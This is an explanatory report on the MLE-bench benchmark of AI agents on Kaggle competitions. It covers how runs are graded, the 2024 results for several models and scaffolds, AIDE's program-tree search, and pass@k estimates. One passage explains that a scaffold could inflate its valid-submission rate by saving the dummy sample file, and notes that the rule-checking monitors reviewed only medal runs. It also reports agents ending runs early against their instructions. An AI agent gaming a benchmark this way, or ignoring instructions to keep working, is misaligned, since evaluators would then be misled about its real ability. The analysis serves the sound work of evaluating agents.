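# Valid submissions and medals on MLE-bench: why AI agents' working solutions often fall short of competitive ones

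## What MLE-bench measures and how its levels are defined

MLE-bench is a benchmark that tests AI agents on machine learning engineering, which includes preparing datasets, training models and running experiments. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. OpenAI announced the benchmark in *MLE-bench* on October 10, 2024. An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the program that prompts the model, runs the code it writes, keeps the history and decides when to stop. A run is one attempt by an agent at one competition, and it produces at most one graded file of predictions.

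MLE-bench grades each run on a series of levels. A run reaches the lowest level if the agent leaves a file behind, and the next if the file is in a form that the benchmark can score. The higher levels are a score better than that of the median human team, and then bronze, silver and gold medals. In the first results, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, found that the best agent produced a scorable file in 83% of runs and won a medal in 17%. By late 2026, the strongest systems produced a scorable file on every competition and won medals on 71 to 76% of them. The gap between the scorable-file rate and the medal rate comes partly from the agents and partly from where the benchmark sets its levels.

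### Kaggle's leaderboards and medals

In a typical Kaggle competition, the organisers publish a description of the problem, a training set with the correct answers (the labels) and a test set without them. Teams train models on the training set, predict the labels for the test set and upload their predictions as a CSV file. Kaggle scores the file with a metric the organisers chose in advance. The metric may be a standard one, such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), or one devised for the competition.

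Many competitions have two leaderboards. The Public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test set while the competition is open, and teams can often submit up to five files a day for scoring. The Private leaderboard uses the rest of the test set and decides the final ranking. The test set is split because a team that keeps adjusting its model to the public score can end up fitting the quirks of that part of the data. Chan and colleagues saw signs of this in Kaggle submissions, so MLE-bench compares agents with the Private leaderboard.

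Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals for high places in a competition's final ranking. The places that earn a medal depend on how many teams took part. MLE-bench applies the same formula to all 75 competitions, including some for which Kaggle gave no medals.

### The 75 competitions

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. Removing the Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, left 586, which they screened by hand. Each competition had to require skills that machine learning engineers use today. It also needed a description clear enough to work from, a metric that the benchmark could compute locally, and training and test data from the same distribution. They avoided datasets in wide use outside Kaggle, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. At least two engineers screened each of the 75 competitions in the final set. Seven more competitions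 form a development split, which people can use to tune an agent without using the 75.

These criteria favour well-defined problems. Every competition has a clear problem statement, a documented dataset and a metric to optimise. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research often includes working out the problem and the metric.

They also labelled each competition by complexity, according to how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, leaving out the time that models take to train:

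| Complexity | Engineer's time | Competitions | Weight of one competition within its split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (also called Lite) | under 2 hours | 22 | 4.5 points |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 2.6 points |
| High | over 10 hours | 15 | 6.7 points |

The Low split includes telling dogs from cats in photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues give the Vesuvius Challenge, in which entrants detect ink in ancient scrolls, as an example of a High competition. The labels describe how hard it is to produce a sensible solution, which may be far from a winning one. Even in a Low competition, a medal can be hard to win if thousands of teams have refined their solutions.

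The last column of the table is simple arithmetic that helps in reading later results. One more medal in a High competition raises an agent's score by almost seven percentage points on that split but only 1.3 on the whole benchmark.

### New test sets and local grading

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues took a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and gave agents the rest to train on. They chose a different size where a tenth made no sense. The taxi competition has 55 million training rows and an original test set of 9,914, so they made the new test set 9,914 rows as well. A competition on segmenting kidney tissue has only eight training samples, and they used three for the new test set. Where the organisers had released the test labels, as in a competition on detecting insults in online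 comments, MLE-bench keeps the original split.

An agent's score therefore usually comes from different test data than the human scores it is compared with. To check that the two are comparable, Chan and colleagues graded each competition's example submission on both test sets and compared the results. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with the leaderboard "especially on average", which is a weaker claim than comparability in every competition. With three test samples, for instance, a single image could move a run far up or down the ranking.

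The comparison with people is also inexact in other ways. Human teams often had weeks or months and could learn from the public leaderboard during the competition. Agents get a day, but they can use models and software libraries that did not exist when many of the competitions ran. When the new test set was taken from the old training set, agents also have somewhat less training data than the original entrants did.

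By default, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. Chan and colleagues ran most agents three times on every competition and reported the mean ± standard error. One pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours. Developers can choose a different setup, as the benchmark requires only a CSV file for each competition, but Chan and colleagues ask them to report the model, scaffold, hardware, runtime and internet access they used.

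### A submission made and a valid submission

The agent must save its predictions as submission.csv in a particular folder. If the file is missing when the run ends, the attempt fails, however good the agent's model is. An attempt counts as "made a submission" if the file exists, and as a "valid submission" if the competition's grader can read the file and compute a score from it.

A grader can reject a file for simple errors, but neither of the two described here sets a minimum score. In a competition on finding hidden messages in images, *mlebench/competitions/alaska2-image-steganalysis/grade.py* rejects a file that has the wrong number of rows, lacks the "Id" or "Label" column, lists different ids from the answer file, or has text or gaps where the predictions should be. The explicit checks in *mlebench/competitions/champs-scalar-coupling/grade.py*, for a competition on predicting magnetic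 interactions between atoms, cover only the columns and the ids.

A grading report for the second competition shows that a valid submission can fall far short of a medal. In *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures*, jvpoulos (2025), a contributor to the code, repaired a fault in how MLE-bench prepared the data, then trained a simple model on a quarter of the training data and graded its predictions. The report lists both "submission_exists" and "valid_submission" as true. The submission scored 0.58 on a metric where lower is better, compared with −0.95 for the median team and −1.90 for the bronze cutoff. The metric averages logarithms of the prediction error, so these scores correspond to typical errors of about 1.79, 0.39 and 0.15. The submission was valid even though its error was about twelve times that at the bronze cutoff.

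An agent could probably get a valid submission without any modelling. Kaggle competitions usually come with a sample submission, a file of dummy predictions that shows the format. For a competition on tracing neutrinos, *mlebench/competitions/icecube-neutrinos-in-deep-ice/prepare.py* builds this sample from the answer file. The script keeps the event ids, sets both angles that entrants must predict to 1, and confirms that the rows, columns and ids still match the answers. An unchanged copy, saved under the right name, would pass every kind of check in the two graders above. It is a fairly safe inference that such a copy would count as valid, because Chan and colleagues scored the example submissions when they compared the old and new test sets.

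MLE-bench requires the agent to train a model and run it on the test set. The agent may not label the data by hand, fill in predictions from the language model's own knowledge, or look up other people's solutions. The two graders can't check these rules because they receive only the finished table, so two separate tools look for violations. One passes a run's logs and code to a language model, which checks for hand-written predictions, calls to outside language models and unauthorised access to data. The other compares the agent's code with public Kaggle notebooks and flags it if the similarity exceeds 60%. In the 2024 experiments, Chan and colleagues ran both tools on the submissions that won medals, reviewed the flagged cases by hand, and found no real violations.

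Thus only the medal figures were checked for rule-breaking. A file of constants that outscored no one would have counted as valid without anyone looking at it. A scaffold could get a perfect valid rate by copying the sample file as its submission at the start of every run, then replacing it with a real model's predictions once they were ready. So a high valid rate is good evidence that an agent finishes its work in the required format, but weak evidence of how good its models are.

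MLE-bench helps agents with the submission format by running a validation server on the same machine. An agent can send the server a file as often as it likes, and the server uses the competition's grader to reply either that the file is valid or with an error message. An agent that always consults the server and acts on the errors should rarely end a run with an invalid submission. The server never returns a score, so it can't help the agent choose between two valid files. A human entrant who uploads to the Public leaderboard learns both whether the file is valid and how it scores. The agent has to set aside some of its labelled data, test its models on that, and rely on the resulting validation score.

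### The median and the medal thresholds

Once a submission has a score, the function *def rank_score()* in OpenAI's code compares it with the human leaderboard. "Above median" requires a score strictly better than the median of all the teams' scores. For a medal, the function takes the score of the human team at the last place that earns one, and the agent must equal or beat it. The places are these:

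| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 teams |

Fractions round down, so 40% of 137 teams is 54 places.

In a competition with 120 teams, the median is at about rank 60. The cutoff is rank 48 for bronze, rank 24 for silver and rank 10 for gold. A submission that just beats the median needs to overtake only twelve more teams to earn a bronze medal.

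In a competition with 2,000 teams, the median is at about rank 1,000. Bronze ends at rank 200, silver at rank 100, and gold at rank 14, because 2,000 teams add four places to the basic ten. A submission that just beats the median is still about 800 places short of bronze.

Suppose an agent's above-median submissions were spread evenly across the top half of each leaderboard. Then 80% of them (48 in 60) would win medals in the small competition and 20% (200 in 1,000) in the large one, even though the agent would be equally good in both. Real submissions are not spread so evenly, and on a crowded leaderboard a tiny improvement in the metric can move a submission up hundreds of places.

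The change from one regime to the other is gradual. Between 250 and 999 teams, the number of bronze places stays at 100, so the share of teams that get at least bronze falls from 40% to 10%. Above 1,000 teams it stays at 10%. The share that get gold keeps falling, from about 8% with 120 teams to 0.7% with 2,000. Chan and colleagues write that the varying thresholds should make a given medal reflect "a similar level of achievement" across competitions. That is plausible if bigger competitions attract more casual entrants, who fill the lower half of the table. The varying thresholds also mean that "above median" and "any medal" can be almost the same test in one competition and very different tests in another.

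MLE-bench's headline measure is the percentage of runs that win any medal. Its designers meant this to be a hard standard. By their count, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, and they took years to do it.

### Reading the levels together

The levels are nested. A run with a medal is also above the median, a run above the median has a valid submission, and a run with a valid submission has made a submission. The one small exception occurs when so many teams tie that the bronze cutoff equals the median score. An agent that matches this score gets a medal but doesn't count as above the median, because the scoring function requires a score equal to or better than the cutoff for a medal and strictly better than the median to count as above it.

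Unlike the other columns, the three medal columns count each medal-winning run only once, under its highest medal. A run that reaches gold is not also counted as silver or bronze, so an agent can have more golds than bronzes. The three columns add up to "any medal".

The version of *MLE-bench* in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, records only three levels for each run: valid submission, above median and any medal. It covers 73 competitions instead of 75, because new users can no longer accept the rules of the other two on Kaggle.

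Dividing one level by a lower one gives a conversion rate, the share of runs at the lower level that also reach the higher one. Here is an invented agent with 100 runs:

| Level | Runs | Conversion from the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Submission made | 90 | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Valid submission | 80 | 80 / 90 = 89% |
| Above median | 40 | 40 / 80 = 50% |
| Any medal (4 bronze, 6 silver, 10 gold) | 20 | 20 / 40 = 50% |

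The headline score is 20%. The conversion rate from valid submission to medal is 20 / 80 = 25%, which is also the product of the last two steps, 50% × 50%. Published tables mostly give percentages of all runs instead of counts, but dividing those percentages gives the same rate because the total number of runs cancels out.

The table shows how this agent's runs fall short of a medal. Ten never produce a submission file, ten more produce one that the grader rejects, forty are valid but do no better than the median team, and twenty beat the median without earning a medal. If the developers fixed every formatting error and those ten rejected runs earned medals at the same 25% rate as the valid ones, the agent would gain two or three medals.

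That last "if" matters because rescued runs may well be worse than the others. An agent is more likely to fail outright on competitions with enormous datasets or unusual formats, where a first working solution also tends to be poor. If the repair brings the invented agent to 90 valid submissions but no new medals, its conversion rate drops from 25% to 22%, even though ten runs have improved and none has got worse. Conversely, an agent that crashed on every hard competition and submitted only on easy ones could have an excellent conversion rate and a poor headline score.

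## One model in three scaffolds, and four models in one: the first results of 2024

Most of the six agents that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 had trouble producing working solutions, as well as making them competitive. The best agent produced a valid submission, meaning a file the grader could score, in 83% of its runs and won medals in 17%. These are the best-known figures from that year, but the other five agents produced valid submissions in only 27% to 55% of their runs.

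The tests consisted of two experiments. To compare scaffolds, Chan and colleagues ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in three of them:

- AIDE, which the company Weco AI designed for Kaggle competitions. It has the model write a complete program, runs the program, records the score and starts again.
- OpenHands, a general-purpose platform for software agents, in which the model works through a problem by calling tools.
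- MLAB, a general-purpose research agent from an earlier benchmark called MLAgentBench. It also works by calling tools.

To compare models, the researchers kept AIDE, the scaffold that had won the most medals, and also ran it with OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro too, but gave up because a filter against reciting existing text kept blocking its output.

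### Results at each level

The table gives percentages of runs and the number of passes through the 75 competitions. The last column also gives one standard error (±).

| Agent | Passes | Made submission | Valid submission | Above median | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 16 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 36 | 70.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
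| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 68.9 | 51.1 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 46.3 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 3 | 59.1 | 52.0 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 3 | 65.6 | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

o1-preview was run 1,200 times and GPT-4o in AIDE 2,700 times, but the other four agents had only 225 runs each. MLAB's medal rate of 0.8% is about two medals. With so few runs, Claude's medal rate in AIDE is indistinguishable from GPT-4o's. The 4.3-point difference between AIDE and OpenHands is more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

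Published versions of these numbers differ slightly. In their breakdown by complexity, Chan and colleagues give overall medal rates of 1.3% for MLAB and 5.1% for OpenHands, and the benchmark's public leaderboard at first listed the same figures. The leaderboard now lists 1.6% for MLAB, 4.9% for OpenHands and 17.1% for o1-preview. The order of the six agents is the same in every version.

### Where the runs were lost

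The conversion rates between the levels were these:

| Agent | Made to valid | Valid to above median | Above median to medal | Valid to medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 84% | 36% | 57% | 20% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 78% | 26% | 60% | 16% |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 25% | 59% | 15% |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 59% | 25% | 45% | 11% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 88% | 14% | 62% | 8% |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 68% | 4% | 42% | 2% |

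Out of every 100 runs with o1-preview, about 53 produced a valid submission that scored no better than the median team, 12 beat the median without winning a medal, and 17 won a medal. Of the rest, 16 left a file that the grader rejected and 2 left no file.

The other five agents failed to produce a valid submission more often than they produced a valid one that didn't beat the median. With GPT-4o in AIDE, 45 runs in 100 had no valid submission, and about 40 had one that was valid but not above the median. For Llama, the figures were 73 and 21.

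The step from an above-median score to a medal varied least across agents. For four of the six agents, between 57% and 62% of above-median runs won medals. The two exceptions, Llama and MLAB, had only about 15 and 4 above-median runs. The agents differed mainly in how often they scored above the median.

The scaffold and the model seem to have affected results at different levels. When GPT-4o moved from OpenHands to AIDE, its valid rate hardly changed (52.0% to 54.9%), but its medal rate almost doubled because a larger share of its valid submissions were good. MLAB produced valid submissions about a fifth less often than AIDE but won medals only about a tenth as often, and only 4% of its valid submissions beat the median. The three scaffolds look fairly similar when compared by valid submissions alone.

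Changing the model inside AIDE changed both the valid-submission rate and the medal rate. If o1-preview's valid submissions had won medals at the same rate as GPT-4o's, it would have won medals in 13.1% of runs (82.8% × 8.7 / 54.9). It won them in 16.9%, so roughly half of its lead over GPT-4o came from producing more valid submissions and half from producing better ones.

### How AIDE searches for a better program

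*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine learning engineering as a search for the program with the best validation score. AIDE keeps every program it has tried in a tree. The root is empty, and every other node holds one complete Python program and its score or error. A link between two nodes means the model wrote the later program by changing the earlier one.

Each round of the search has four steps:

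1. A fixed rule decides what to do. If the tree has too few first drafts, AIDE drafts a new program. If it has a broken program that has not used up its allowance of repairs, AIDE debugs it. Otherwise AIDE improves a working program, usually the one with the best score.
2. AIDE sends the model the chosen program, a summary of earlier attempts and a small preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.
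3. The model writes a new program. For a draft, it first outlines a plan. For a repair, it reads the error log and tries to keep the overall approach. For an improvement, it makes exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the change in score has a clear cause.
4. AIDE runs the program and adds it to the tree with its result.

In a hypothetical run on a competition to detect insults, AIDE starts with three drafts. The first counts words and scores 0.84. The second adapts a pretrained language model and crashes because it runs out of GPU memory. The third uses decision trees and scores 0.82. AIDE then has the second program repaired to process fewer comments at a time, and it runs and scores 0.88. This is now the best program, so AIDE tries to improve it. A new learning rate raises the score to 0.89, but a change to the text cleaning then lowers it to 0.87. The next improvement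 starts from the 0.89 version, so the failed change uses up time but does no lasting harm.

When the search ends, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score, which isn't always the one that would do best on the test set.

The summaries matter because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Many agents add every command and its output to one growing history, which eventually fills the window. AIDE starts each round from one program and a short summary, so the hundredth round needs little more text than the tenth. Still, one pass through the 75 competitions with o1-preview used 127.5 million tokens (pieces of words) of input, an average of 1.7 million per competition.

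An agent that keeps trying can produce a valid submission even if most of its programs fail, because it needs only one that works. *MLE-World* (2026) ran AIDE with a small model on 17 of the Low competitions, with eight hours for each. AIDE executed an average of 145 programs per run, and only 13% of them finished without an error, yet 78% of the runs ended with a valid submission.

Jiang and colleagues also compared o1-preview with and without AIDE on the 22 Low competitions:

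| | Without AIDE | With AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 63.6% | 92.4% |
| Above median | 13.6% | 59.1% |
| Gold | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| Any medal | 7.6% | 36.4% |

The share of valid submissions that beat the median tripled, from 21% to 64%, while the share of above-median submissions that won a medal rose only from 56% to 62%. Most of these researchers work at Weco AI, so they have an interest in the result, and the medal rate with AIDE has a standard error of 7.9 points. But the pattern matches the comparison of scaffolds by Chan and colleagues, where AIDE also helped mostly by getting more of the valid submissions above the median.

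The same search rule may help explain why so many valid programs stayed below the median. AIDE improves its best program one change at a time, so it can settle on an approach that no single change makes much better, even when a different approach would score higher. Jiang and colleagues describe something like this in tests on seven AI research tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of human experts during the first six hours, but the experts caught up when they had more time. On one task, AIDE kept patching the same solution instead of finding a new strategy.

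### Why OpenHands and MLAB stopped early

Under all three scaffolds, the model had instructions to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. In OpenHands and MLAB, it often ended the run early anyway, sometimes within the first few minutes. It could do this because it chose each next action, and finishing was one of the options. MLAB runs ended early even though Chan and colleagues had rewritten the description of the scaffold's "Final Answer" tool to discourage its use until the model had exhausted every way to improve.

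The model cannot end an AIDE run. AIDE's loop is ordinary code outside the model, and it prompts the model for another program each time one is returned. The loop stops after 24 hours or when the tree reaches a maximum size, which was 500 programs according to the main text of *MLE-bench* and 2,000 according to its list of settings.

An agent that stops after its first working program can easily produce a valid submission, but it hasn't tuned that program or tried an alternative. This fits the results for OpenHands. Of the files it submitted, 88% were valid, which was the best rate, but only 14% of those valid files scored above the median, one of the lowest rates. Stopping early is probably not the whole explanation, because the scaffolds also differed in their prompts, tools and available memory. OpenHands could use only 100 GiB of the machine's 440 GB.

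The general-purpose agents could choose their tools, which also gave them more ways to go wrong. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window. Chan and colleagues shortened the output of several MLAB tools and fixed other obvious faults, but expected others to remain.

### Missing and rejected files

AIDE originally judged a program mostly by its validation score. A program could therefore look excellent while leaving no predictions to grade. Chan and colleagues made several changes to prevent this:

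- They rewrote AIDE's internal prompts to stress that the program must create a valid submission.csv.
- They made AIDE check whether each program had created the file, and treat the program as broken if it had not. AIDE would then try to repair it.
- They changed the choice of the final program to take account of the file as well as the score.
- They shortened very long data previews and handled data files with the wrong extension.
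- They enforced a stricter format for the feedback on each program, and made AIDE wait and retry when a model provider limited its requests.

GPT-4o produced this feedback in all the AIDE runs, whichever model wrote the programs. Chan and colleagues expected this to have little effect because the step is mostly about formatting.

After these changes, o1-preview almost always left a file (98.4%), but the grader rejected about one file in six. The check for whether a file exists would not catch a missing column or the wrong number of rows, but the validation server would. The prompts encouraged agents to use the server, but Chan and colleagues found from the transcripts that they did not always do so. MLAB was also given a dedicated tool called "Validate Submission", yet it still had the lowest valid rate of the three scaffolds with GPT-4o.

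Other runs failed before producing a usable file. Agents in all three scaffolds ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run. They also rarely mentioned how long their code would take, although the prompts included the total time, the hardware and the time remaining. AIDE allowed a single program to run for up to nine hours, so three slow programs could use up the whole day.

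Chan and colleagues give no counts for these causes, but later studies of AIDE give some figures. In the eight-hour runs in *MLE-World*, the 2.8% of AIDE's programs that hit the time limit took up half of all execution time. *MLZero* (2025), which introduces a competing agent, sorts AIDE's failures on 46 datasets by type. The most common, affecting 28% of the datasets, was "API hallucination", in which the model calls library functions or options that do not exist. These percentages may not apply to the 2024 experiments, which used different models and competitions.

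### More golds than bronzes

When o1-preview won a medal, it was usually gold. It won gold in 9.4% of its runs, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, counting each run only under its best medal. The other agents show the same pattern with smaller numbers. The pattern seems odd at first because a competition always has fewer gold places than bronze ones. A competition with 2,000 teams has 14 gold places and 100 bronze places, so an agent whose medals fell evenly across the medal places would win about seven bronzes for every gold.

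The most likely explanation is that golds come from a few competitions that an agent wins repeatedly. *MLE-World* reports golds by competition for six versions of AIDE, with 306 runs in total. Those runs won 31 golds, 17 of them from 18 submissions to the competition on insulting comments. Only 50 teams had entered that competition, so the top five places earned gold. Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no golds. These runs are from 2026 and can't show which competitions o1-preview won in 2024, but they show that one easy competition can account for most of the golds when an agent wins it in every pass.

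Newer pretrained models probably help produce such wins, since they might put an agent ahead of everyone in an old competition with few entrants.

In some competitions the medal cutoffs are also so close together that an agent has little chance of scoring between them. The most extreme example is the competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect score of 1.0. Only 122 places earn a medal, so the cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold are all 1.0. A perfect submission wins gold, and any lower score, even 0.99996, wins nothing. In a competition on toxic comments, the cutoffs listed in *MLZero* run from 0.9864 for bronze to 0.9874 for gold, a difference of 0.001.

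The replacement test sets may distort the medals too. *KompeteAI* (2025) reports that scores on them can diverge significantly from real leaderboard rankings. This could raise or lower an agent's ranking, but it can't explain the gold medals for detecting insulting comments, because MLE-bench uses the original test set for that competition.

On average, o1-preview won seven golds per pass. Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank, but they warn against taking the comparison literally because the medals, test data and tools differ slightly from those of the human entrants. If the golds do cluster, the comparison has a further limit, because seven golds from the agent's best few competitions are weak evidence of how it would do in the others.

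### Medals by complexity and problem type

The medal rates in the three complexity splits were as follows:

| Agent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 34.3 ± 2.4 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 10.0 ± 1.9 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 19.0 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 1.0 |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 ± 4.9 | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 2.3 ± 2.3 |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 11.5 ± 3.4 | 2.2 ± 1.3 | 1.9 ± 1.9 |
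| MLAB, GPT-4o | 4.2 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

About 60% of o1-preview's medals came from the Low competitions, which make up 29% of the benchmark. Surprisingly, o1-preview and GPT-4o did no worse in AIDE on the High competitions than on the Medium ones. The High split has only 15 competitions, so a 10% medal rate means 1.5 medals per pass, and one or two competitions that happened to suit the agents would be enough to produce this result. The complexity labels also don't measure how hard a medal is to win.

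The differences between problem types were larger:

| Problem type | AIDE, o1-preview | AIDE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Image regression (predicting a number from an image) | 60.0 ± 8.4 | 26.9 ± 5.1 |
| Sequence to sequence (such as rewriting text in a standard form) | 45.7 ± 8.5 | 19.5 ± 4.5 |
| Signal processing | 42.9 ± 8.5 | 29.9 ± 5.3 |
| Training language models | 33.3 ± 8.0 | 9.1 ± 3.3 |
| Image to image | 25.0 ± 7.3 | 0.0 |
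| Audio classification | 24.5 ± 6.0 | 19.8 ± 3.7 |
| Tabular data | 18.9 ± 3.3 | 18.8 ± 2.2 |
| Image classification | 17.9 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Text classification | 11.7 ± 2.5 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| Text regression | 5.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0 |
| 3D segmentation | 2.8 ± 2.8 | 0.0 |

None of the six agents won a medal in the remaining eight types: image segmentation, object detection, video classification, image to text, multimodal problems, forecasting, fine-tuning large language models, and other text problems. Chan and colleagues break down only the medal results by type, so it is unclear whether the agents failed to produce valid submissions in these types or produced valid ones that scored too low for a medal. Some types contain very few competitions, so a high medal percentage may reflect success in only one or two.

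On tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), the choice of model hardly mattered. All four models won medals in 17.5% to 20.0% of their runs with AIDE, and so did GPT-4o in OpenHands. The advantage of o1-preview came from images, text and other kinds of data. Llama won medals only in tabular problems and image classification.

The agents won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Chan and colleagues note that the recent competitions are often harder. The models may also have seen more discussion of the older competitions in their training data. To test for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, using the average probability the model gave to each successive token. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They also rewrote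 all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate in AIDE was 8.4 ± 1.0% with the new descriptions and 8.5 ± 0.6% with the originals. Memorised solutions therefore seem to have contributed little to GPT-4o's results, although these tests don't cover the other models.

### The claim that AIDE beats half of human competitors

In April 2024, six months before MLE-bench appeared, Weco AI announced that AIDE could outperform half of Kaggle competitors. Chan and colleagues estimated that the best models available then would beat the median on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time.

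The original claim came from 16 competitions with tabular data, most of which need no GPU. Jiang and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo and submitted its predictions to Kaggle by hand. On average, AIDE beat 51.4% of the human entrants, and it beat the median in eight competitions. It beat 13% of entrants in its worst competition and 92% in its best. On a broader set of 63 competitions, which also included images and time series, AIDE beat the median in 49%.

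The 16 submissions went to Kaggle itself, so their rankings are in one respect better evidence than MLE-bench's, which mostly rely on replacement test sets. But the result depends on the choice of competitions, and Chan and colleagues conclude that theirs are more difficult. Failed runs also lower the MLE-bench figure, because a run without a valid file counts as not beating the median. They can't account for the whole difference, though, since only 26% of the valid submissions that GPT-4o produced in AIDE beat the median.

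## Repeated attempts at the same competition

All the medal rates in the 2024 results are for a single attempt at each competition. Because an agent's results vary between attempts, Chan and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal if it tried the same competition several times, starting from scratch each time.

### The pass@k formula

Their measure, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. The k stands for the number of attempts allowed:

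pass@k = average over competitions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of runs the agent made at a competition, and c is the number that won a medal. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) of those picks include no medal. Dividing the second count by the first gives the chance that k runs picked at random all miss a medal, and one minus that is the chance that at least one wins a medal.

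AIDE with o1-preview made 16 runs at each competition. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to select eight of them. If one run in 16 won a medal, 6,435 of the selections exclude that run, so the competition contributes 50% to pass@8. If four runs won, only C(12, 8) = 495 selections exclude all four, and the competition contributes 96%.

| Medals in 16 runs | Contribution to pass@1 | Contribution to pass@8 |
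|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 19% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 96% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

A competition where the agent wins a medal a quarter of the time counts almost as much towards pass@8 as one where it always does. So pass@8 is close to a count of the competitions where the agent wins a medal at least occasionally, while pass@1 is the medal rate for a single attempt.

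The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate as long as the attempts at a given competition are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states the same condition for a related measure. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives an answer that is too low on average because it treats the observed rate, c/n, as the agent's exact chance of success when it is only a rough estimate. With one medal in 16 runs, it gives 40% instead of 50%.

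Chan and colleagues report pass@k only for k up to half of n, the total number of attempts, so up to 8 for o1-preview and 18 for GPT-4o. When k is close to n, the possible sets of k attempts are nearly identical, so the estimate is based on very little data.

### What more attempts achieved in 2024

With AIDE, both o1-preview and GPT-4o roughly doubled their scores by the sixth attempt. O1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's score with one.

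Repeated attempts probably help AIDE because each run starts with new drafts, which may lead to a better approach than an earlier run's. But eight attempts at all 75 competitions take up to 14,400 GPU-hours and, at o1-preview's average rate, about a billion input tokens.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts. Some of the experiments behind the system card ran for up to 100 hours, so this figure may not be directly comparable with the 34.1%. o1, the model that followed o1-preview, scored about the same with few attempts, but its released version reached only about 24% with ten. If two agents win equally often per attempt and one scores higher over ten, that agent's medals must be spread over more competitions, while the other wins the same ones repeatedly.

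### Medals concentrated in some competitions

If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal on every attempt at every competition, it would fail eight times in a row 23% of the time (0.831^8). Eight attempts would therefore win a medal in 77% of competitions, or about 58 of the 75. The observed figure is 34.1%, or about 26. For GPT-4o with six attempts, the same calculation gives 42%, against an observed 17.0%.

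The calculation assumes that attempts at the same competition are independent and that all competitions are equally hard for the agent. The first assumption is plausible because no run could learn from another, but the second must be badly wrong.

o1-preview's results fit a simple pattern in which it won medals in about half of its attempts at 26 competitions and in none of its attempts at the other 49. With one attempt per competition, it would then win medals in 17% of competitions, and with eight, in just under 35%. The real chances surely vary more than this, and the 37% with ten attempts may reflect a few competitions where o1-preview had a small chance. Still, it had little or no chance of a medal in most of the competitions.

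No agent won a medal in eight of the problem types, which supports this. If GPT-4o with AIDE had had even an 8% chance of a medal per attempt at one of those competitions, its 36 attempts would have given it a 95% chance of winning at least one there.

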